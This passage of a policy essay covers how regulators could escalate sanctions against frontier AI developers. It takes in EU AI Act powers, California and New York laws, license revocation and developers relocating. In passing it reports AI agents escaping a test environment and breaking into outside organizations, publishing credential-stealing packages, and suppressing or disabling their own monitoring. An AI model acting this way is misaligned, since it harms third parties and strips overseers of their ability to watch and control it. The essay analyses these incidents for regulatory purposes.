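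Critics can fairly say that these limits were late. Wells Fargo's cap came 17 months after the first big fine, and the public had known about the fake accounts all that time. The FAA acted within three weeks of the door-plug failure, but that was almost five years after the second crash. Both regulators acted against companies the public was already angry with. It would be much harder to impose such limits on a popular company because of a worrying inspection report.

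Part of the delay might be avoidable if a law listed a growth limit among the ordinary sanctions and specified what triggers it, because officials wouldn't have to invent the measure during a scandal. Wells Fargo's seven years under a cap also weren't necessarily a failure, since the bank could have left sooner by fixing its problems sooner. But in none of the four histories did a regulator limit a very large firm before the public knew something had gone badly wrong. These are all famous cases, so quieter and earlier interventions could be missing, but they don't support the idea that a growth limit would prevent a first disaster.

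### AI developers and their customers

Governments and businesses increasingly build their work around a few AI models. If a regulator revoked a leading developer's license, all of that developer's customers would lose the service at once, perhaps including parts of the regulator's own government. The developer could also count on its customers to lobby for it, on top of its own political spending. The cases of the banks and Boeing would give it good reason to doubt that a regulator would ever revoke its license.

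A freeze would be easier to impose. The regulator could let a developer keep selling its existing models but bar it from releasing more capable ones or starting larger training runs until examiners accepted its fixes. The conditions imposed on Wells Fargo could be used almost unchanged, since an outside reviewer can check whether a developer's safety staff have the authority its policies give them. Members of Congress have proposed legal limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though for somewhat different purposes.

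AI customers can often switch suppliers faster than airlines can, because large airliners come from only two main makers, both with long waiting lists. If a competitor's model can do the same work, losing one developer might be painful but bearable, as losing Andersen was. The threat of revocation is therefore more credible than it would be for Boeing, at least the first time. However, competitors would need enough spare computing capacity to take on the customers, and one closure would leave even fewer large developers in the industry.

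Developers' finances depend on growth in a way Boeing's and Wells Fargo's did not. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments equals about eleven years of revenue at its October 2026 rate. A long freeze on revenue could therefore bankrupt a developer, and suppliers and lenders would press the government to lift the freeze. A freeze on new models alone would do less harm at first, since sales of existing models could keep growing. But competitors would keep releasing better models, and within a year the developer might have lost most of its customers. A regulator would probably have to limit either kind of freeze to weeks or months, whereas the Federal Reserve could restrict Wells Fargo for years.

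Limiting production at a badly run aircraft factory limits the danger, because each additional plane adds a similar amount of risk. Freezing an AI developer's growth, however, does nothing about a dangerous model that the public already has. That model can serve millions more people without anyone building anything, and thieves who copy it can run it without the developer's permission.

The grounding of the 737 MAX is a good precedent for withdrawing an AI model that customers depend on. The FAA could ground the plane for twenty months partly because airlines had other planes to fly. AI customers would have a similar fallback if developers kept their previous model ready to take over. A regulator could require this in advance and test it with occasional drills, so that officials deciding whether to withdraw a model would know that hospitals and government offices could keep working without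 it.

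## The sanctions AI regulators hold and their first uses

As of December 2026, the European Commission has by far the broadest powers over frontier AI developers of any regulator in Europe or the United States. It can question a developer, test its models, demand changes, impose fines and take a model off the EU market. American states can mostly collect reports and sue, and the federal government relies on cooperation that no statute requires. Nearly all of these powers took effect in 2026.

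### What the European Commission can do

According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission's AI Office enforces the act and can start with a "structured dialogue", which corresponds to persuasion at the base of the pyramid. If dialogue isn't enough, the Commission can formally request documents under Article 91. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so even the mildest formal letter contains a threat. The principle of minimal sufficiency would favor leaving the threat out, though including it does warn companies about the fines.

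If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Officials can also make the developer turn off logging so that it can't see which tests they ran. With these powers, the AI Office doesn't have to rely on developers' own results the way English fishing inspectors relied on crews to report their catches.

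Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen it. ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, accepted similar promises from the country's big banks, and the Hayne royal commission thought it relied on them too much.

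The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with revenue of $70 billion, that is $2.1 billion, or about eleven days of sales. If such a company could gain $1 billion by skipping a safety test, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of having to pay was at least 48 percent (1/2.1). The act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so for a company that doubles its revenue every year, the cap is about 1.5 percent of current sales.

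The same maximum fine applies whether a developer sends misleading documents, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to withdraw it. The Commission can impose smaller fines for lesser violations. But unless the Commission fines each violation separately, a company that already expects the maximum doesn't risk a larger fine by also keeping a dangerous model on sale. Ayres and Braithwaite's diagram of five offenses and two punishments illustrates the same problem.

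Before it can fine a developer, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. These measures resemble the emergency order in ARI's proposal. Officials don't need a judge's approval to impose them, but they do need evidence that the developer has probably broken the act. A developer that followed every rule and still built something dangerous might fall outside this power.

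The Commission also has to find out that something has gone wrong. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the act defines these by consequences such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. A cyberattack that damages nothing physical may not count. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the act covers a model that a developer uses only internally.

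### State laws and federal requests

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by asking a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

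The state will probably learn little from the incident reports. LawAI points out that three of SB 53's four categories of critical incident apply only after physical harm has occurred. For example, a developer whose frontier model is stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The report can be brief, and the law doesn't let the office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. In the repeated game, even a fairly patient developer could cheat at a detection rate this low. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments.

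New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. This makes the penalties a small enforcement pyramid, although even $3 million is trivial for a large developer.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to submit unreleased frontier models for a government assessment up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) notes that taking part is voluntary and that the order forbids any mandatory license or permit for developing models. Liu thinks voluntary standards can become binding when the government is also a large customer. For example, federal cybersecurity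 guidance began as voluntary in 2014 and became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017, with their technology budgets at stake.

The blocked releases that ARI describes are much less voluntary. ARI names no model and calls the government's criteria "unspecified". If its account is right, federal officials are already using one of the most severe sanctions in the pyramid without a statute, written reasons or a clear route of appeal. Developers also can't learn from the sanction, because they don't know what conduct would have avoided it. Some companies may be agreeing to wait because they worry about what else the government could do to them.

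In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on February 27 that he intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. Days later, the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. It ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

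A federal judge in California concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. But an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to LawAI. Although the dispute was about contract terms, not a safety violation, a developer that watched it might treat a voluntary federal request as the first step toward exclusion.

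### Proposals that are not law

Several members of Congress want to replace these informal arrangements with a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have few rules to enforce before that point. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release advanced models, which suits irreversible harms. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government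 limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A fourth bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A daily penalty would discourage stalling, but the amount is too small to deter the largest developers. A violation lasting a year would cost at most $91 million, which Anthropic earned in about ten hours at its October 2026 rate.

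### The missing levels

In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, the legal scholar Orly Lobel (2025) classifies approaches to AI governance from softer to harder and from collaborative to adversarial, and argues that the choice among them should depend on context. She also wants governments to pay attention to skills, competition and infrastructure. This kind of classification helps a legislature see which tools it has, but an enforcement agency also needs a rule for moving from one to the next.

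The table arranges the existing powers in roughly the order a responsive regulator would use them. New York's penalties apply from January 2027.

| Level | European Union | California and New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Structured dialogue | Informal contact | Voluntary review before release |
| Demand for information | Formal request, backed by fines | Incident reports and other filings | No specific power |
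| Examination of a model | Same access as an employee | No specific power | Only if the developer agrees |
| Correction | Binding commitments and requested measures | Only through a court | No specific power |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | No specific power |
| Halt to one model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU | Only through a court | Reported by ARI, without published criteria |
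| Limit on a company's growth | No specific power | No specific power | No specific power |
| Loss of license | No license exists | No license exists | Executive order forbids licensing |

The European pyramid has most of its levels up to halting a single model. The Commission might be able to use its power to restrict a model's availability to impose something like a growth limit, for example by barring new customers, but it hasn't tried. California's pyramid is broken in Scott's sense, because SB 53 gives the state no option between seeking a $1 million penalty, which a large developer would hardly notice, and asking a judge to change how the company operates.

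Criminal prosecution is also uncertain. LawAI sees a plausible argument that the main American law against computer hacking covers a developer whose models break into other companies' systems. But prosecutors would have to show intent, and the developer may not have intended the break-ins. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers that recklessly cause them.

### What revoking a license would mean

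Neither the EU nor the United States licenses frontier developers, so regulators there have no license to revoke. China comes closer, because it requires many public AI services to register before they launch. If a Western legislature did create a license, it would have to decide which activities require one. A nursing home that loses its license has to close, but an AI developer sells access to its models, uses them in its own work and trains new ones, and a regulator could stop any of these without stopping the others.

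| Order | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End public access | Sales, and misuse by customers | Training and internal use |
| Stop training | Work on more capable models | Sales and internal use of existing models |
| Stop internal use | Accidents inside the company, and research that relies on its models | Sales of existing models |

Ending public access is the easiest sanction to verify, since anyone can check whether the service still works. It also harms customers the most, and it may not remove the danger. In July 2026 an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for a break-in at another company, which taking ChatGPT off the market would not have stopped.

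An order to stop training would let customers keep using existing models while preventing the developer from building more dangerous ones. To check compliance, officials would need to know what the developer's computers were doing, including any it rents. The developer could save a half-trained model and resume work as soon as the order ended, so a short halt would do little more than delay it.

Internal use is the hardest to police because employees can run a model without any outsider noticing. The regulator would need inspectors inside the company or reliable records of computer use. An order to stop internal use could also interfere with safety work, because engineers use models to find flaws in other models and to monitor them. A sensible order might allow supervised tests and forbid other internal use.

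None of these orders can recall weights that a developer has already published. Companies such as Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek have let the public download some of their models. A regulator could make the developer remove its own copy and ask other websites to do the same. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights could still run, change and share the model.

Revocation is not really an incapacitative sanction for a developer that publishes its weights. The prospect of losing its business may still deter the company, but revocation doesn't remove the danger once the weights are public. The regulator would have to examine such a model before publication, when it can still prevent the release.

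Revocation would also leave behind the weights of unpublished models. Arthur Andersen had little of value left once its staff and clients had gone, but a bankrupt AI developer would still own a model that cost billions of dollars, and its creditors would want to sell it. A license law should therefore specify who takes custody of the weights and who may buy them. Otherwise, the most severe sanction in the pyramid could result in the sale of a dangerous model to a less careful owner.

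### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, long before the AI Act applied, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for using such data in training, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after OpenAI added privacy information, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

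This nearly reverses the enforcement pyramid, since the halt came first, then the negotiation, and the fine about 21 months later. It supports the idea that a regulator can open with a strong measure and still get cooperation. The authority's demands were specific, and OpenAI could regain access by meeting them.

The circumstances made compliance easy, though. ChatGPT was four months old, few businesses depended on it, and Italy was a small part of its market. The changes also took little work compared with repairing a model that deceives its users. OpenAI might have fought much harder if a regulator had demanded months of new safety research, or if the order had applied worldwide.

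### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the AI Office, describes the Office's supervision until then as very cooperative. The Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24.

The Commission likely sent the requests on August 24, and it announced them publicly on September 1. Mills writes that they were sent on September 1, but AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission announced that day that it had sent them, and that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had posted about them on LinkedIn the weekend before.

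More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets of requests. The larger set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The other went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

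Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. If those developers had answered the same questions in conversation, that is how responsive regulation should work. It could also mean that companies with good access to officials avoided a formal record. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

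Staffing may limit what the AI Office does with the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with the new powers had 36 people. Agence Europe had earlier counted 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140 staff, and McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the office was adding 38 people. The figures of 36, 40 and 38 are so close that some may describe the same team.

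Thirty-six people amount to about one for each company that received a request, though they would be plenty for half a dozen frontier developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Hiring is slow because employees must be EU citizens and the office is under pressure to balance nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Some applicants take other jobs while they wait. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the office with technical questions but doesn't replace full-time examiners.

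### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) were active, and about 700 joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organizations during testing.

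The AI Office had begun questioning both companies by mid-October, before Uuk reported it in November. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the questioning an investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the office sent formal requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough.

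This would be a small, proper escalation from voluntary disclosure to a legal demand. But Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, as did the questions sent to advanced developers in August. The "inquiry" may therefore be the August requests under another name rather than a second step. AFP reports that such requests can precede a formal investigation. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a fine or a withdrawal.

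The law may not support much more. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never on the EU market. LawAI argues that the act applies anyway, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on July 9, during the episode. A court might accept this argument, but a regulator would rather not base its first large case on it, given ASIC's early defeats in court.

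OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not an episode in May when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks the unclear definition of a serious incident may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report it. An examiner couldn't fairly treat the silence as concealment until the Commission settles what developers have to report.

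### California's suit

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation. He sued on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

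Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It is asking a judge to order changes in how the company operates and to make it give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These demands go far beyond anything in SB 53. They also depend on a judge accepting that the way a company tests software can be a public nuisance.

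California's dealings with OpenAI somewhat resemble an enforcement pyramid. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement to keep an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state later opened an investigation and then sued. Tightening the agreement would have been a natural middle step, and a settlement may still do that.

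A responsive regulator escalates when a firm resists, but OpenAI says it has cooperated with Bonta's office, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta may have sued because he thinks these efforts were inadequate. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which suggests it may not have fixed the problem. But Bonta could also have sued because the break-in was so serious, regardless of OpenAI's response. Both reasons are defensible, and other developers would draw different lessons from each.

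OpenAI also complains that California singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The comparison is reasonable because Anthropic's models got into three organizations, though the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and lasted days. Yeung's objection to the pyramid suggests that Bonta should be able to explain the difference in treatment by the harm or the conduct, not by which company is the easier target.

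Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the October report about monitoring. A state can hardly ignore published evidence, but other developers will notice that these disclosures were used in a lawsuit and may disclose less. Regulators learned most of what they know about these incidents from the companies. LawAI suggests shielding developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. A narrower rule might prohibit penalties for reporting an incident but still allow them for the carelessness that caused it.

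On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over ChatGPT's alleged harms to the public, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first suit by a state against the company. Florida wants damages, court orders and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court counted each affected user as a violation, the penalties for 100,000 users could reach $1 billion.

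### Too early to see a pyramid at work

No regulator has yet taken a frontier developer up an enforcement pyramid step by step. The AI Office has so far moved only from conversation to formal questions. California went from an investigation to a lawsuit without trying a smaller penalty, Italy began by ordering a halt, and the Defense Department went from failed negotiations to exclusion within days. If federal officials are holding back models, outsiders can't see whether they tried anything milder first.

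The AI Office's restraint in its first four months is not evidence against the theory. If serious cases were as rare as in the Clean Air Act data, a regulator with 30 companies would expect about one every seven years, and almost certainly none in that time. The true rate is probably higher, since frontier developers have already had several alarming incidents, but a captured or understaffed agency would have produced the same record so far as a successful one.

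If a developer sends the AI Office incomplete answers, the obvious response is to demand access to its model, which requires no new law and harms no customers. If the office instead sent a second letter and then a third, all 30 companies would learn that it won't use the other levels of its enforcement pyramid.

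## Whether AI developers can escape sanctions by relocating

A developer that faces a large fine or an order to halt a model may try to leave the jurisdiction instead of complying. A nursing home can't, because it has to be where its residents are. An AI developer can have its headquarters in one country, train its models in a second and sell them in a third. Whether relocating helps depends on which of these operations it moves and what triggers the sanction.

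### Four kinds of exit

Some rules apply to a company because of where it is based, and others because of where it sells. The EU's AI Act is mainly the second kind, so a developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore but kept selling in the EU would face the same European fines as before.

| Exit | What the developer can escape | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Moving headquarters | Duties and licenses that depend on where a company is based | Fines and bans wherever it sells |
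| Moving training | Local inspections of data centers and orders to stop training | Rules on selling the model, and export controls on chips |
| Withdrawing a product from a market | Future fines and conditions on selling it there | Fines for past violations, and the rules of every other market |
| Releasing from another jurisdiction | Approval that its home country requires for releases made there | Rules wherever customers use the model |

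Relocating helps a developer only if its parent company moves. US export controls on advanced chips, for example, cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance confirming that the license requirement depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters (BIS, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies wherever the subsidiary operates. A Chinese developer gains nothing under this rule by opening an office in Singapore, but it might gain a lot by making a Singapore company its parent.

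Withdrawing a product may not end a developer's duties. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. If so, a developer that stopped selling a model in Europe but kept using it inside its business there might still have to answer to the AI Office.

Releasing a model from another jurisdiction works best as a way to escape sanctions when anyone can download the model, because a regulator can't recall weights that a foreign affiliate has already published.

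### When leaving pays

A company that cares only about money will relocate if the expected cost of the sanctions it would avoid exceeds its moving costs plus the profit it would lose. Fines for past conduct don't affect this decision, because the company would still owe them after leaving.

A hypothetical developer has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion and earns a quarter of it in the EU, at a 20 percent profit margin. The maximum EU fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would cost it $1.2 billion once, while leaving the EU would cost it $2 billion in profit every year, even if moving were free. If it weights each year's profit at 0.8 times the year before, as in the repeated game, its future EU profits are worth $10 billion, or more than eight maximum fines.

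The result depends heavily on the margin.

| Profit margin on EU sales | Yearly profit lost by leaving | Maximum fines that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | Five every three years |
| 12% | $1.2 billion | One a year |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | Five every twelve years |

By leaving the EU, a developer would lose what its EU customers pay minus the cost of serving them. That amount could be large even at a company that reports an overall loss, because training a model costs the same whether or not Europeans use it. But a developer with more customers than its chips can serve could sell the same computing capacity elsewhere, so it would lose little by leaving, at least until it had chips to spare.

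By the same test, a small country can't simply copy the EU. If a country provides 3 percent of the same developer's turnover, the developer makes $240 million a year in profit there. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would equal five years of that profit, so a developer that expected such a fine even once every four years would do better to leave.

Besides fines, a developer that stays in the EU may bear the cost of delayed releases. Suppose the EU demanded a safety test that would delay a new model by several months, and that delaying it worldwide would cost $3 billion. Leaving the EU and giving up a year of profit there would cost less, but the developer could usually save even more by releasing the model on time elsewhere and later in the EU. This partial withdrawal is much more likely than leaving altogether.

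### Factories, taxes and websites

Economists have long tested whether strict environmental laws drive industry to "pollution havens" with weaker ones. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most. For the average industry, the rise in net imports attributed to regulation equaled about 10 percent of the growth in trade. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Rema Hanna, 2010) found that tighter air pollution rules led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent.

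Regulation moves some factory production abroad, but most of it stays. Factories are a fairly good comparison for AI training, since a developer that trains abroad can still sell at home, just as a factory that moves to Mexico can still sell to Americans. The comparison doesn't work well for rules on sales, because a company can't escape an import ban by moving its factory.

Companies respond to taxes too. In *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment*, Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen (2003) combined earlier studies and found that a typical estimate was a 3.3 percent rise in foreign investment when a country cut its tax rate by one percentage point. In *Relocation of Headquarters and International Taxation*, Johannes Voget (2011) found that about 6 percent of multinationals had moved their headquarters to another country within a decade. Voget estimated that raising the home country's tax on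 foreign profits by 10 percentage points would increase that share by 2.2 points, or more than a third.

Companies can move profits abroad on paper while most of their staff and customers stay where they are. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimates that multinationals shift 36 percent of the profits they make abroad to tax havens. A safety law that depended on a developer's legal address would probably be as easy to avoid as a tax based on that address.

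The closest precedent for the AI Act is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018 and also covers foreign companies that serve Europeans. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the arrival of new ones. Nieman Lab reported that more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking European visitors two months after the law took effect. The largest technology companies stayed, but the relocation test predicts that a local newspaper in Ohio will leave, because it has hardly any European readers to lose.

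Some companies instead apply EU rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites and found that sites cut back the data they shared with outside technology firms, including sites that the GDPR didn't bind. AI developers might do the same with safety tests, since a test done for Europe covers the same model elsewhere. They could more easily limit other measures to Europe, such as blocking certain requests or keeping a model off the market.

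### Threats and delays in Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that the company would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply. Two days later Altman wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year and later signed the EU's code of practice. It had also lobbied officials privately to soften the act, and Time magazine reported that some of OpenAI's suggestions ended up in the text. The threat may have helped get them adopted, but ordinary lobbying could have been enough.

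The withdrawals that did happen were narrower. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU nearly four months after the United States and Britain. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The models' license gave no rights to developers based there, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on the models. When Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing personal data, ChatGPT was unavailable there for only four weeks.

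These delays seem to form a pattern. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported research that linked slower releases to privacy law. But European rules don't explain every late release in Europe. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off all access to some models in June because it couldn't reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU also had to wait for that model. Neither fines nor more lenient enforcement by the EU would have removed a restriction on foreign users.

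### OpenAI and California

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a possible headquarters move. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit business. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that $19 billion of funding was at risk and that a spokesperson denied any concrete plans to move.

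The state dropped its objections the next month in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and to giving 21 days' notice before its nonprofit parent consents to a move. In the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the headquarters commitment as one of the concessions the state had won, alongside protections for safety and charitable assets.

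A state that counts a company's decision to stay as a victory may have made concessions to get it. Outsiders can't tell what Bonta would have demanded if OpenAI had been certain to stay. But the agreement made leaving less useful. Neither party can end it alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes, so OpenAI's safety committee would still have its promised power to halt a release if the company moved to Texas.

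California also sued OpenAI thirteen months later over the Hugging Face break-in, even though the company could move. Moving wouldn't undo the break-in, and OpenAI would surely still want Californian customers. Before the suit, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Manus leaves China

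Manus, which sells an AI agent that can write code and do market research, was founded in Beijing. In April 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued Manus at $500 million, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). That July, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved its parent company to Singapore.

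Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, writes that Manus's move got around both American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. In December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion and said no Chinese ownership would remain.

China's government began a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. It barred the two cofounders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). On April 27, 2026, the government ordered the parties to undo the sale, although employees had already joined Meta and investors had received their money. A Chinese lawyer quoted by Caixin Global thought the legal grounds included restricted technology exports, Manus's relocation and cross-border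 data transfers.

By June, Manus's original investors were planning to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture based in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that in September the company was independent again under its founders.

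Moving its headquarters therefore did not free Manus from a government that still had power over its founders. Gordon mentions that moves to Singapore similarly disappointed TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein. But the case is weak evidence about moving a frontier developer, because Manus runs on other companies' models and had no training to relocate. China also acted to keep technology from a rival rather than to improve safety, and a democratic safety regulator shouldn't want to hold executives in the country to win a dispute over testing. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may respond by starting their companies abroad, which no order to undo a sale can prevent.

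### Threats that nobody carries out

A developer's threat to leave can weaken a regulator even if it is a bluff. Suppose that suspending a developer would prevent $500 million of expected harm to a state, but the developer's departure would cost the state $10 billion in taxes, jobs and services. The suspension is worthwhile only if the chance of departure is below 5 percent, so the developer only has to persuade officials that the chance is at least that high.

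Officials may need little persuading to back down from a severe sanction when a developer threatens to leave, because voters would notice the loss of a famous employer but not an accident that the sanction prevented. If the developer learns that officials think this way, the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid no longer deter it. Officials can more easily resist this pressure when imposing a small fine than a suspension, because few people believe that a company would relocate over a small fine.

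Companies can also use the threat of relocation before an enforcement pyramid exists, while legislators are deciding how high to set the penalties. A bluff is most useful then, because nobody can yet check it against the burden of an actual sanction.

Developers can threaten to move their headquarters out of California, but their threat to the EU is mostly to withdraw products. An American developer that withdrew from Europe would do to itself much of what the AI Office's most severe sanction would do. The threat can still work if European businesses depend on the model more than the developer depends on them. Keeping a replacement model ready for emergency withdrawals, as a regulator might require, would also weaken this threat.

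### Markets, chips and agreements

The simplest response to relocation is to apply the rules to any developer that sells in the market, wherever it is based, as the EU did. The relocation test suggests this should work when the market provides a quarter of a developer's turnover. It doesn't help against a developer that trains a dangerous model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe, even though the model could still attack European computers or be stolen. The EU may also find it hard to collect fines from a company with few assets there, and the company's home government may take its side.

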